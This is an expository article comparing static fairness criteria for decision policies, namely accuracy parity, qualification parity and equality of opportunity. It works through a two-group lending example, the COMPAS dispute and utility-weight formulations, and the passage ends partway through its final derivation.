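# Static fairness criteria for decision policies: qualification parity, accuracy parity and equality of opportunity compared

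## Decisions, hidden qualifications and groups

Static fairness criteria are statistical tests of a decision policy, the rule by which an institution accepts some applicants and rejects others. Each test compares how two groups of people, such as men and women, fare in a single round of decisions. Banks use such policies to lend, employers to hire and universities to admit students, often with software that predicts how applicants will perform. Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed dozens of these tests, and the three compared here can give very different results. Qualification parity holds when the same share of each group is qualified, for instance able to repay a loan. Accuracy parity holds when the institution decides correctly about the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity, a much broader ideal in political philosophy, here means only that the institution accepts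 the same share of the qualified people in each group.

The same decisions about the same applicants can pass one of these tests and fail the other two, as the example of a bank with two groups of customers shows.

### A lender that cannot see who will repay

Suppose a bank offers one kind of loan. For every applicant, it knows a set of features, X, such as income, debts and past repayments, and the applicant's group, Z, which is 1 or 0. It most wants to know the applicant's qualification, Y, which is 1 if the applicant is able to repay and 0 if not. But it has to make its decision, A, before it learns Y, where A is 1 to accept and 0 to reject. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) sets up the problem this way and uses a loan application as its illustration.

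A policy gives the probability of acceptance for each combination of features and group:

π(x, z) = P(A=1 | X=x, Z=z)

Many policies use only the probabilities 0 and 1, so everyone with the same file gets the same answer. The definition also allows probabilities in between, as in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019). A value of 0.3 means that the bank accepts three in ten applicants with the same file.

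A bank makes errors because an applicant's file does not determine whether they would repay. Suppose 100 applicants from the same group have identical files, and 70 of them would repay. If the bank accepts them all, it makes 30 bad loans. If it rejects them all, it turns away 70 good customers. If it accepts half of them by lottery, it can expect to make 15 bad loans and turn away 35 good customers. Nothing in the files separates the 70 from the 30, so no policy can reliably avoid mistakes. Formally, the decision A is independent of the qualification Y given the file X and the group Z.

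The bank can still estimate how likely an applicant is to repay and choose the decision that earns it more on average. Valdrighi and colleagues write the decision-maker's reward as R = A(Y − c), where c is the cost of accepting someone. A rejection earns nothing, a repaid loan earns 1 − c and a default loses c. Accepting an applicant who will repay with probability α therefore earns α − c on average, so the bank gains by accepting whenever α is above c. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, let the gain on a good loan and the loss on a bad one vary independently. The break-even probability is then the loss divided by the sum of gain and loss, so a bank that earns 10 on a good loan and loses 30 on a bad one should accept applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 0.75. If a higher credit score always means a higher chance of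 repayment, the bank can apply this rule as a cut-off score. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best policy is still a cut-off when the bank must also satisfy equality of opportunity, although the cut-off may then differ between the groups.

The bank receives the reward. The applicants' stake in the outcome is called their utility, and the general formula for comparing groups uses utility.

### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

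Two possible qualifications and two possible decisions make four combinations.

| | Accepted (A = 1) | Rejected (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Qualified (Y = 1)** | true positive | false negative |
| **Unqualified (Y = 0)** | false positive | true negative |

Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. In *How is fairness measured in practice?*, Putman, Lewis and Rudoler reviewed 312 articles that assessed predictive algorithms on real data and found that about 80% of all uses of a fairness metric relied on a confusion matrix.

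Four rates matter for what follows, each computed separately for group i:

- The qualification rate, p_i = P(Y=1 | Z=i), is the share of the group that is qualified. Many authors call it the base rate.
- The true positive rate, P(A=1 | Y=1, Z=i), is the share of the group's qualified members whom the bank accepts.
- The true negative rate, P(A=0 | Y=0, Z=i), is the share of the group's unqualified members whom the bank rejects.
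- Accuracy, P(A=Y | Z=i), is the share of the whole group about whom the bank decides correctly.

Accuracy is an average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, weighted by how many people in the group are qualified and how many are not:

accuracy = p_i × (true positive rate) + (1 − p_i) × (true negative rate)

The table can also be read by column, which gives the share of accepted people who are qualified. Predictive parity requires this share to be equal across groups. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), workers in a hiring setting may care most about rates among people with the same qualification status as themselves, and employers about rates among people who received the same decision.

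A difference in qualification rates alone can make positive forecasts wrong more often in one group than in another, even when the forecast is right equally often for the qualified members of both groups and for the unqualified members of both. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) shows this with invented figures for people on parole. Of 1,000 women, 500 stay out of trouble and 500 do not, and the forecast is right for about 60% of each. The men's figures differ only in that twice as many fail to stay out of trouble, and the forecast is still right for about 60% of each kind. But a forecast of success is wrong for 57% of the men who receive one, compared with 40% of the women.

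### Two groups of 1,000 applicants

Now give the bank 1,000 applicants from each group.

| | Group 1 accepted | Group 1 rejected | Group 0 accepted | Group 0 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qualified** | 480 | 120 | 180 | 120 |
| **Unqualified** | 160 | 240 | 160 | 540 |

For every 1,000 applicants in each group, the bank rejects 120 who would have repaid and accepts 160 who will not. That makes 280 mistakes, so its accuracy is 0.72 in both group 0 and group 1.

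However, the bank wrongly rejects 120 of the 600 qualified applicants in group 1 and 120 of only 300 in group 0. A qualified applicant therefore has a 20% risk of rejection in group 1 and a 40% risk in group 0, which gives true positive rates of 0.8 and 0.6. Accuracy is still equal across the groups because group 0 has far more unqualified applicants, and the bank correctly rejects 540 of those 700, compared with 240 of 400 in group 1.

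The disparity, written Δ, is the figure for group 1 minus the figure for group 0.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Qualification rate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True negative rate | 0.60 | 0.77 | −0.17 |

So the bank satisfies accuracy parity exactly, misses equality of opportunity by 0.2 and misses qualification parity by 0.3. It could truthfully answer an accusation of bias by saying that it is wrong about both groups equally often, but creditworthy applicants from group 0 are still twice as likely to be wrongly refused as those from the other group. The 0.3 gap in qualification existed before the bank reviewed any applications.

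Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in the field. "Treatment equality", for example, has two meanings. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, list it as another name for equality of opportunity, while Berk and colleagues use it for an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives across groups. The bank's ratio is 120 to 160 in both groups, so it satisfies treatment equality as Berk and colleagues define it, but not as Bian and You do. The meaning of "positive" also varies. For the lender it means a qualified or accepted applicant, whereas in criminal justice it usually means a person who reoffends.

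The example also simplifies real lending. It has one group attribute with two values, and Bian and You note that most existing measures can handle no more than that. It counts every wrongful refusal equally, whether the applicant needed the money for a holiday or an operation. It also assumes that the number of rejected applicants who would have repaid is known. A real lender never learns this number, a problem known as selective labels.

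### What "static" means

All of these figures describe one round of decisions. A static criterion assesses "only the immediate impact", as Zhang and colleagues put it, and leaves out what the applicants do next. Someone who gets a loan may use it to build a business and be a better risk the following year, or may feel less pressure to keep their finances in order. Zhang and colleagues call these the "leg-up" effect and the "lack of motivation" effect. Either one can change the qualification rates, and therefore the figures in the next round's table.

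A bank can meet a static criterion every year and still not bring the groups closer together. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) describes a central finding of research on repeated decisions, which is that fairness imposed in each round may fail over the whole period or even harm the disadvantaged group. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the same constraint narrows the gap in qualification under some conditions and widens it under others. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) calls static snapshots crucial but warns that they often miss long-term effects. Static criteria still matter because an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses has a complaint now, regardless of how qualification rates change later.

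### The COMPAS dispute

The choice among group criteria became a public question in May 2016, when the American news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). COMPAS, a commercial product from Northpointe, rates defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing further crimes. Courts in several states used such scores in decisions about bail and sentencing. The reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked which of them the police arrested again within two years.

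ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, which fit the lender's table if "qualified" means no new arrest and "accepted" means a low score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

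The fit is imperfect, since a score only informs a judge's decision and an arrest is only a proxy for a crime, but the pattern is close to the bank's. Accuracy was 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants. Among people with no new arrest, however, only 55% of Black defendants had received a low score, against 77% of white defendants. ProPublica reported the remaining 45% and 23%, whom COMPAS had wrongly rated as higher risk. Among people who were arrested again, COMPAS had made the opposite error more often for white defendants, rating 48% of them low risk, against 28% of Black defendants. Overall, 49% of Black defendants and 61% of white defendants had no new arrest.

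In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, the company argued that the scores were right about 60% of the time for both races, and that a test which is correct equally often for both cannot be biased. The exact figures, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, are the shares of people with medium or high scores whom the police arrested again. This makes it an argument from predictive parity, although both sides spoke of "accuracy". Both sides calculated correctly, but they divided the same counts by different totals.

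The dispute spread quickly. A commentary in the Washington Post (2016) found "a subtle ethical question" in it, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court mentioned it in a ruling that upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. By the end of the year, four groups of scholars working independently had concluded that no score could satisfy both sides while Black and white defendants had different rearrest rates. One of these scholars, Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University, reinterpreted the Broward County scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. The share of correct predictions then rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants and stayed at 59% for white defendants, so the gap in the measure Northpointe relied on grew from four points to ten.

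Almost all of this argument was about differences between groups, a focus that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks is too narrow. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he asks whether it would have been just to use COMPAS if the reporters had found no racial disparity, since people also dispute whether a state may detain anyone for a crime they have not yet committed.

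## One formula: the gap in expected utility between groups

ProPublica and Northpointe both measured how often COMPAS was right, but they averaged over different people. One formula covers both calculations and all three criteria compared here. Applying it requires choosing what counts as a good result for a person and which people to average over.

Valdrighi and colleagues build the formula in three steps. They give each person a utility, U(Y, A), which depends only on the person's qualification and on the decision. They then take the expected utility, in other words the average, of the people in group i who meet a condition C_i:

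μ_i = E[U(Y, A) | C_i]

Finally, they subtract one group's average from the other's:

Δ = μ_1 − μ_0

A policy is fair if |Δ| is at most ω, a small tolerance (0.05 in the experiments). The condition C_i always requires membership in group i and may add another requirement, such as being qualified. If a correct decision has a utility of 1, a wrong one has a utility of 0, and C_i requires only membership in group i, then μ_i is the bank's accuracy for that group. The bank in the running example decides correctly for 72% of each group, so Δ is 0.

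With more than two groups there is no single difference to take. Valdrighi and colleagues then subtract the lowest group average from the highest:

Δ = max μ_i − min μ_j

Suppose the bank had a third group and made the right decision for only 66% of its members. Δ would be 0.06, and the bank would fail at a tolerance of 0.05 even though it treats the first two groups equally well. This version of Δ can never be negative, so it no longer shows which group has the higher expected utility. It also leaves out every group between the two extremes.

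The applicant's utility can differ widely from the bank's reward, R = A(Y − c). If c is 0.5, the bank gains 0.5 on each loan that is repaid and loses 0.5 on each default. It earns 160 from the 1,000 applicants in group 1, where 480 repay and 160 default, but 10 from the 1,000 in group 0, where 180 repay and 160 default. Its accuracy is the same for both groups. The bank must earn as much as it can while keeping |Δ| within the tolerance. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, treat reward and fairness as separate goals and look for the policies that cannot do better on one without doing worse on the other.

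### Four weights

With four possible outcomes, four numbers are enough to define a utility. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, write them as w_dy, where d is the decision and y the qualification:

- w11 is the utility of a qualified person whom the bank accepts.
- w10 is the utility of an unqualified person whom the bank accepts.
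- w01 is the utility of a qualified person whom the bank rejects.
- w00 is the utility of an unqualified person whom the bank rejects.

The utility of any one person is then

U = w11·A·Y + w10·A·(1 − Y) + w01·(1 − A)·Y + w00·(1 − A)·(1 − Y)

For each person, exactly one of the four products of A and Y equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the formula simply picks out the right weight. Write TPR_i and TNR_i for the true positive and true negative rates of group i. The average over the whole group is

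μ_i = p_i × [w11 × TPR_i + w01 × (1 − TPR_i)] + (1 − p_i) × [w10 × (1 − TNR_i) + w00 × TNR_i]

Only the group's qualification rate and these two rates matter here. Each criterion comes from a choice of weights and a choice of people.

| Criterion | w11 | w10 | w01 | w00 | Average over | Group 1 | Group 0 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | everyone | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
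| Qualification parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | everyone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Demographic parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | everyone | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Equality of opportunity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | the qualified | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Predictive parity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | the accepted | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

For accuracy parity, the formula reduces to the weighted average from the previous section. With these weights, a correct refusal counts as a benefit to the person refused.

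For qualification parity, a qualified person gets a utility of 1 whether the bank accepts or rejects them. The first bracket becomes TPR_i + (1 − TPR_i), which is always 1, and the second becomes 0, leaving only p_i. The bank's decisions in this round therefore cannot change the result.

Demographic parity assigns a utility of 1 to everyone who receives a loan, so μ_i is the acceptance rate of group i. The bank's gap of 0.30 happens to equal the gap in qualification between the groups. In each group, the bank wrongly accepts 160 people and wrongly rejects 120, so it accepts 40 more people than are qualified.

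Equality of opportunity uses the same weights as accuracy parity but averages only over qualified people. For them, a correct decision is an acceptance, so the average is the true positive rate, which must be equal across groups. Averaging over accepted people instead gives the share of them who are qualified, and predictive parity requires that share to be equal across groups.

### Who has a claim

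A single set of weights can make the bank's decisions look fair, unfair to group 0 or unfair to group 1. In the next table, the accuracy weights stay the same and only the people change.

| Share of correct decisions among | Group 1 | Group 0 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| the qualified | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| the unqualified | 0.60 | 0.77 | −0.17 |
| the accepted | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
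| the rejected | 0.67 | 0.82 | −0.15 |

Equalized odds requires the gap to be zero among both the qualified and the unqualified. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica's figures correspond to those two rows, and Northpointe's figures correspond to the row for the rejected.

Baumann and colleagues call the extra condition in C_i a "claim differentiator", a feature that separates people with different moral claims to the utility, for reasons such as need, merit or what they deserve. Accuracy parity has no claim differentiator, because it compares whole groups. Equality of opportunity uses Y as the feature and compares only people with Y = 1. The feature can also be something other than Y or A. For example, a bank that considers income a legitimate reason for treating applicants differently might compare the two groups' acceptance rates within each income band.

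The claim differentiator is one of four choices in their framework, along with the utility, the groups to compare, and the pattern that makes a distribution just, which need not be equality. They would compare groups only if membership is plausibly at least a weak cause of the inequality, so that a chance correlation does not count as unfairness. A later version of the framework, in Baumann's *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), describes all four as normative choices that are usually hidden in technical details.

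According to Baumann and colleagues, a bank that adopts equality of opportunity as its fairness criterion for lending to men and women implicitly assumes that a loan is worth the same to every applicant, and that only those who would repay have a claim worth considering. Both assumptions are open to dispute. The criterion ignores the possibility that a loan may help or ruin someone who cannot repay it.

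A mistake in the condition can make a criterion meaningless. Valdrighi and colleagues define equality of opportunity with the condition Y = 1, but later, when discussing repeated decisions, they write A = 1. This must be a misprint, since a footnote again gives Y = 1. Their utility for this criterion is A itself, and the average of A among people with A = 1 is always 1. The gap would therefore be 1 − 1 = 0 for any policy that accepts at least one person from each group. The bank could lend to all 600 qualified applicants in group 1 and only one of the 300 in group 0 and still satisfy the criterion. Elsewhere in the paper, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a lender who looks only at accepted applicants will always find a gap of zero.

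### What a gap of zero depends on

Nobody knows exactly what a loan is worth to an applicant, so it matters how far the verdict depends on the weights. For equality of opportunity it hardly does. The average among the qualified involves only w11 and w01:

μ_i = w01 + (w11 − w01) × TPR_i

Subtracting one group from the other gives

Δ = (w11 − w01) × (TPR_1 − TPR_0)

Baumann and colleagues conclude that Δ is zero exactly when the true positive rates are equal, as long as w11 and w01 differ from each other and each has the same value in both groups. The weights for unqualified people can take any value. If w11 and w01 were equal, a qualified applicant would get the same utility from either decision, so Δ would be zero under every policy.

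They prove similar results for demographic parity and predictive parity, among others. They do not include accuracy parity or qualification parity, but the same algebra applies to both.

| Criterion | Average over | The weights must satisfy | Δ is the gap in rates times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of opportunity | the qualified | w11 ≠ w01 | w11 − w01 |
| Predictive parity | the accepted | w11 ≠ w10 | w11 − w10 |
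| Demographic parity | everyone | w11 = w10 and w01 = w00, with w11 ≠ w01 | w11 − w01 |
| Accuracy parity | everyone | w11 = w00 and w10 = w01, with w11 ≠ w10 | w11 − w10 |
| Qualification parity | everyone | w11 = w01 and w10 = w00, with w11 ≠ w10 | w11 − w10 |

In every row, adding the same constant to all four weights, or multiplying them all by the same nonzero number, doesn't change which policies have a gap of zero. The multiplier can be negative, so equal rates would still give a gap of zero if acceptance were a burden, such as selection for a tax audit.

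The size of a gap depends on the unit of utility. Suppose a loan is worth $1,000 more than a refusal to a qualified applicant. The bank's gap of 0.2 in true positive rates is then a gap of $200 per qualified applicant. Measured in thousands of dollars, the gap is 0.2. Measured in tens of thousands, it is 0.02, which is within a tolerance of 0.05. A tolerance is therefore meaningful only for a fixed unit of utility. Some analysts avoid this problem by dividing one group's average by the other's instead of subtracting, but a ratio changes when every weight rises by a constant. The bank's ratio is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and adding 1 to every weight makes it 1.6/1.8, or about 0.89.

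The three criteria that average over everyone are more sensitive to the choice of weights, because all four weights enter the sum. The bank satisfies accuracy parity exactly. But suppose a correct refusal is worth only half as much to an applicant as a loan they can repay, so w00 is 0.5. The average utility is then 0.60 in group 1 and 0.45 in group 0, a gap of 0.15. Most of group 0's correct decisions are refusals, so the bank's zero gap under accuracy parity depends on the assumption that a correct refusal is as good for the applicant as a loan they can repay.

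Using different weights for each group can also reverse the result. If qualified people in group 0 have fewer other sources of credit, a loan may be worth a third more to them. Their average utility is then 0.6 × 4/3 = 0.8, the same as in group 1. The bank now treats qualified applicants equally under the formula, although it still refuses them twice as often in group 0. Most people would draw the opposite conclusion, that refusing someone with no alternative is worse. The formula gives this result because the utility of a refusal is set at zero for everyone. If a refusal harms people in group 0, and so has negative utility, their average falls and the gap returns.

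Weights can also describe what happens to people after the decision. In an invented example from Baumann and colleagues, a new drug cures a cancer but gives some patients severe side effects. Over the following year, a patient loses 0.4 years of healthy life without the drug, 0.8 with the drug and side effects, and none with the drug and no side effects. The drug is therefore worth taking only for patients with at least a 50% chance of avoiding side effects, and the hospital treats only those patients. Patients from a minority group have lower chances on average, so the hospital treats fewer of them. To reach demographic parity by treating more of them, it would have to include people with, for example, a 40% chance. Such a patient can expect to lose 0.48 years with the drug and only 0.4 without it. Under demographic parity, every treatment counts as a gain, so this change would count as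 progress for the minority.

Realistic weights also have a drawback. Under equality of opportunity, the bank's best policy is to accept everyone whose probability of repaying is above a cut-off. Wilms and Heitz prove that with general weights, the best compromise between reward and fairness may be to accept people in one group only if their probability is below a cut-off. The bank would then favour the applicants in that group who are less likely to repay over those who are more likely to, a practice that critics call cherry-picking.

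### When the decision changes the outcome

Whether an applicant can repay a loan does not depend on the bank's decision. In other cases, the decision affects the outcome. Prison, for example, may make one person more likely to reoffend and prevent another from reoffending. Blandin and Kash (2023), in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, show that equality of opportunity then has a loophole if "qualified" means only that the person was not seen to reoffend.

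In an example adapted from Imai and Jiang, a judge releases or detains 500 people from each of two groups. Release counts as acceptance. The people fall into four types according to how they would react to each decision.

| Type | Would reoffend | Group 1 released | Group 1 detained | Group 0 released | Group 0 detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | never | 160 | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| Backlash | only if detained | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
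| Preventable | only if released | 80 | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| Dangerous | in either case | 20 | 80 | 30 | 120 |

The people who do not reoffend are everyone of the safe type, those of the backlash type whom the judge released, and those of the preventable type whom the judge detained. There are 300 such people in each group, and the judge released 180 of the 300. The release rate among these people is 60% in both groups, so the judge satisfies equality of opportunity on the observed outcomes.

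But the judge detained 40 backlash people in group 0 and only 20 in group 1. None of the 60 would have reoffended if released. Because detention led them to reoffend, they no longer count as qualified, and the figures don't show the judge's harsher treatment of group 0. Blandin and Kash call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Their remedy is to define a person as qualified if some possible decision would have given the person at least a minimum benefit while keeping the decision-maker's cost below a maximum. Here the qualified people are the safe and backlash types, who would not reoffend if released. The judge released 180 of the 240 qualified people in group 1 (75%) and 180 of the 260 in group 0 (69%), and so fails the test.

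The remedy is sound in principle but hard to apply, because nobody observes what the same person would have done under the other decision. The judge's records do not show who belongs to the backlash type. Blandin and Kash suggest estimating this with causal inference methods, which require their own assumptions. The bank does not have this problem because Y already describes what an applicant could do with a loan. When decisions do not affect qualifications, Blandin and Kash's definition reduces to ordinary equality of opportunity.

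Blandin and Kash also differ from Valdrighi and colleagues in how they summarise utility. They allow a comparison of averages but prefer to compare the share of each group whose benefit reaches a threshold, since a few extreme values can dominate an average. As they argued in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021), a threshold also separates the question of how to measure welfare from the question of what level is acceptable. For instance, income may be a good measure of welfare everywhere, even though the acceptable level varies from place to place.

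The choice of threshold can decide the result, as Blandin and Kash's test on German credit data shows. The data cover 1,000 loan applicants, grouped into men and women. Blandin and Kash compared six algorithms and assumed that applicants and lender have the same interests. A correct decision gives the applicant 0, a wrongful refusal −1 and a default −5, and any result of −1 or better counts as good. Fairness appeared to come at a cost to the lender when they measured it by demographic parity or equality of opportunity, but they found no such trade-off with their new measure.

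A serious weakness of this measure is that it counts a wrongful refusal as a good result, so it records only whether people avoided default. In the running example, 840 of the 1,000 applicants in each group avoid default, and the bank gets a perfect score even though it wrongly refuses qualified applicants from group 0 twice as often. A bank that refused everybody would also get a perfect score. This happens because the weights and the threshold treat the applicants' interests as identical to the lender's.

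Translating a criterion into utilities can also change it by accident. For accuracy parity, Blandin and Kash require the groups to have equal shares of qualified people with a good result and equal shares of unqualified people without one. Accuracy parity itself requires only that the sum of these two shares be the same in each group. If the good result is a loan, the bank fails the stricter version, because qualified applicants with a loan make up 48% of group 1 and 18% of group 0.

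### Equal utility and envy

*Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, by Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, adapts two ideas from economists' work on fair division to groups. One of them, group equitability, requires two groups to get the same average utility from the decisions made about their own members, within a small tolerance. This is the same formula as that of Valdrighi and colleagues, except that a group can be any set of people, so no separate condition C_i is needed. To get equality of opportunity, Hossain and colleagues treat the qualified members of each original group as the two groups to compare.

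Group envy-freeness, by contrast, requires that the members of a group, on average, like their own decisions at least as much as they would like the decisions the other group received. Each comparison therefore involves only one group's preferences.

Hossain and colleagues prove that equal utility and envy-freeness both reduce to demographic parity if acceptance is worth 1 to everybody and rejection 0, provided that neither group may envy the other. The two criteria can differ when people want different things. Suppose that one person wants outcome A, another wants outcome B, and both receive B. The first person doesn't envy the second, because they have the same outcome, but the first person's utility is 0 and the second's is 1.

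The bank's gaps in demographic parity and qualification parity are both 0.30, but only the first involves envy. With the weights for demographic parity, group 0 has an average utility of 0.34 from its own decisions and would have 0.64 from group 1's, so it envies group 1 by 0.30. With the weights for qualification parity, decisions don't affect utility, so group 0 averages 0.30 whichever decisions it receives and does not envy group 1, although group 1's average is twice as high. The framework of Hossain and colleagues covers accuracy parity and equality of opportunity but does not cover qualification parity, because it requires each person's utilities from the possible decisions to add up to 1. A person who is indifferent between a loan and a refusal would then get 0.5 from each, whether qualified or not, and the gap would be zero.

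Under an earlier definition by Zafar and colleagues, a group has no envy if it prefers its own decisions to those it would have received if its members had presented themselves as members of the other group. Hossain and colleagues object that a lender could meet this definition while rejecting everyone in group 0. The lender's rule for group 1 could accept everyone in group 1 but recognise people from group 0 by their other features and reject them. Group 0 would then gain nothing from switching rules, so it would have no envy. Hossain and colleagues instead compare group 0's decisions with those that group 1 actually received, so group 0 would have envy in this case.

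Economists who study fair division usually avoid averaging utilities across people, because one person's utility may not be on the same scale as another's. Hossain and colleagues reply that utility in automated decisions often stands for something with a common scale, such as money or the chance of getting the preferred outcome. This is plausible for a loan of a fixed size, but less so if applicants need the loan for very different purposes. Group envy-freeness has the same problem, because it also averages over the different people within a group.

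## Accuracy parity: equal shares of correct decisions

Accuracy parity requires an institution to decide correctly about the same share of each group:

P(A=Y | Z=1) = P(A=Y | Z=0)

Berk and colleagues call this criterion "overall accuracy equality", one of five criteria that make up what they call total fairness. They report that people seldom use it because it "does not distinguish between accuracy for successes and accuracy for failures".

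Northpointe defended COMPAS with a related idea, "accuracy equity". It compared the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. The AUC was the same for Black and white defendants. Berk and colleagues note that equal AUCs are not the same as equal accuracy. The share of a group's members who reoffend affects its accuracy but not its AUC.

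### How mistakes offset each other

The bank can be right about an applicant in two ways, by accepting a qualified one or by rejecting an unqualified one. The two shares of the group add up to the weighted average introduced earlier:

accuracy_i = p_i × TPR_i + (1 − p_i) × TNR_i

For the bank in the running example, this gives

- group 1: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 + 0.24 = 0.72
- group 0: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.77 = 0.18 + 0.54 = 0.72

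Two thirds of the correct decisions in group 1 are loans, while three quarters of those in group 0 are refusals. To see how the gap comes to zero, write p_m, TPR_m and TNR_m for the averages of the two groups' figures. The gap in accuracy then splits exactly into three parts:

Δ = p_m × (TPR_1 − TPR_0) + (1 − p_m) × (TNR_1 − TNR_0) + (p_1 − p_0) × (TPR_m − TNR_m)

| Source of the gap | Calculation | Contribution |
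|---|---|---|
| Different treatment of the qualified | 0.45 × 0.20 | +0.090 |
| Different treatment of the unqualified | 0.55 × (−0.171) | −0.094 |
| Different qualification rates | 0.30 × 0.014 | +0.004 |

Qualified applicants are much more likely to get a loan in group 1 than in group 0, which alone would create a nine-point gap in accuracy. The bank closes this gap by identifying unqualified applicants more reliably in group 0, but that does not help the 120 qualified applicants it refuses there.

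Offsetting can go much further. Suppose the bank keeps its decisions about group 1 and rejects all 1,000 applicants from group 0. It is then right about the 700 who could not repay, so its accuracy for group 0 is 0.70. The gap is 0.02, well within a tolerance of 0.05. If the bank instead lends to only 20 of the 300 qualified applicants in group 0 and rejects everyone else in that group, the gap is zero.

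*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives a hiring example in which every wrong decision about a woman harms her and every wrong decision about a man helps him. An employer considers eight women and eight men and decides correctly about five of each. Seven of the women are qualified, but the employer rejects three of those seven. Only two of the men are qualified, and the employer hires both of them along with three unqualified men.

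A bank can also fail accuracy parity when equally qualified people have the same chance of a loan whichever group they come from. If the bank accepted 80% of qualified applicants and rejected 60% of unqualified ones in both groups, its accuracy would be 0.72 for group 1 and 0.66 for group 0. It would fail at a tolerance of 0.05, and the whole gap would come from the third part of the formula, 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.06.

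### Weighting the two kinds of correct decision

Berk and colleagues themselves caution that the criterion treats true negatives and true positives as equally desirable. When that is not the case, they call for a cost-weighted version. For example, a true positive might count twice as much as a true negative, which they equate with a false negative being twice as bad as a false positive. Their "positive" is a person who fails on parole, but the idea also applies to the lender.

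When the aim is to compare groups, however, these are two different tests, and the bank passes only one of them.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, with loans counted twice | 2 × 480 + 240 = 1,200 | 2 × 180 + 540 = 900 | 0.30 |
| Mistakes, with wrongful refusals counted twice | 2 × 120 + 160 = 400 | 2 × 120 + 160 = 400 | 0 |

In the first row, a bank that made no mistakes would score 1,600 for group 1 and 1,300 for group 0. The real bank scores 400 points lower in each group, so the gap of 300 comes entirely from the difference in qualification rates, and a perfect lender would fail the criterion too. In the second row, no choice of weights can produce a gap, because the bank makes the same number of each kind of mistake in both groups. Both versions still divide by the whole group, so cost weights don't account for the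 fact that the mistaken refusals in group 0 fall on only half as many qualified applicants.

### Does a correct refusal benefit the applicant?

In terms of utility, accuracy parity requires a correct refusal to be worth as much to the applicant as a loan they can repay. This is partly reasonable, because a loan can ruin a person who cannot repay it, but avoiding a loss is not the same as making a gain. In the lending simulation of Valdrighi and colleagues, an applicant's credit score rises by one point if they repay a loan, falls by one if they default and stays the same if the lender refuses them. If these changes are the utilities, a correct refusal is worth 0, the same as a wrongful one. The bank's decisions would then raise the average score by 0.32 points in group 1 and by 0.02 in group 0.

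The assumption is even harder to defend outside lending. Valdrighi and colleagues also apply accuracy parity to simulated bail decisions, where acceptance means bail and rejection means jail. A defendant who is jailed and would have reoffended gets a utility of 1, the same as one who is rightly released, though few defendants would consider the two outcomes equally good.

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, derive the same criterion by counting errors instead of correct decisions. They define a person's advantage as what the person gets minus what the person deserves. Accuracy parity follows if everyone deserves the same and a wrong decision counts as an advantage of 1 and a correct one as 0. Reversing the weights doesn't change which policies pass. Heidari and colleagues see a basic ethical problem in counting all errors alike, because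 some help the person and others do harm. If an employer uses software to set salaries, an employee who earns more than they deserve counts the same as one who earns less.

One could also defend accuracy parity by arguing that an institution owes every group equal care in judging its members. This argument doesn't count a refusal as a benefit to the applicant. But accuracy is a poor measure of care, because it also depends on the qualification rate. In the example with accuracies of 0.72 and 0.66, the bank was as good at recognising qualified applicants in one group as in the other, and the same was true of unqualified applicants, so the accuracies differed only because the qualification rates did.

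### Why a lender may come close without trying

The utilities behind accuracy parity describe the bank's interests better than the applicants'. With the cost of acceptance, c, at 0.5 as before, the bank's accuracy for a group is

accuracy_i = (1 − p_i) + 2 × (average reward per applicant in group i)

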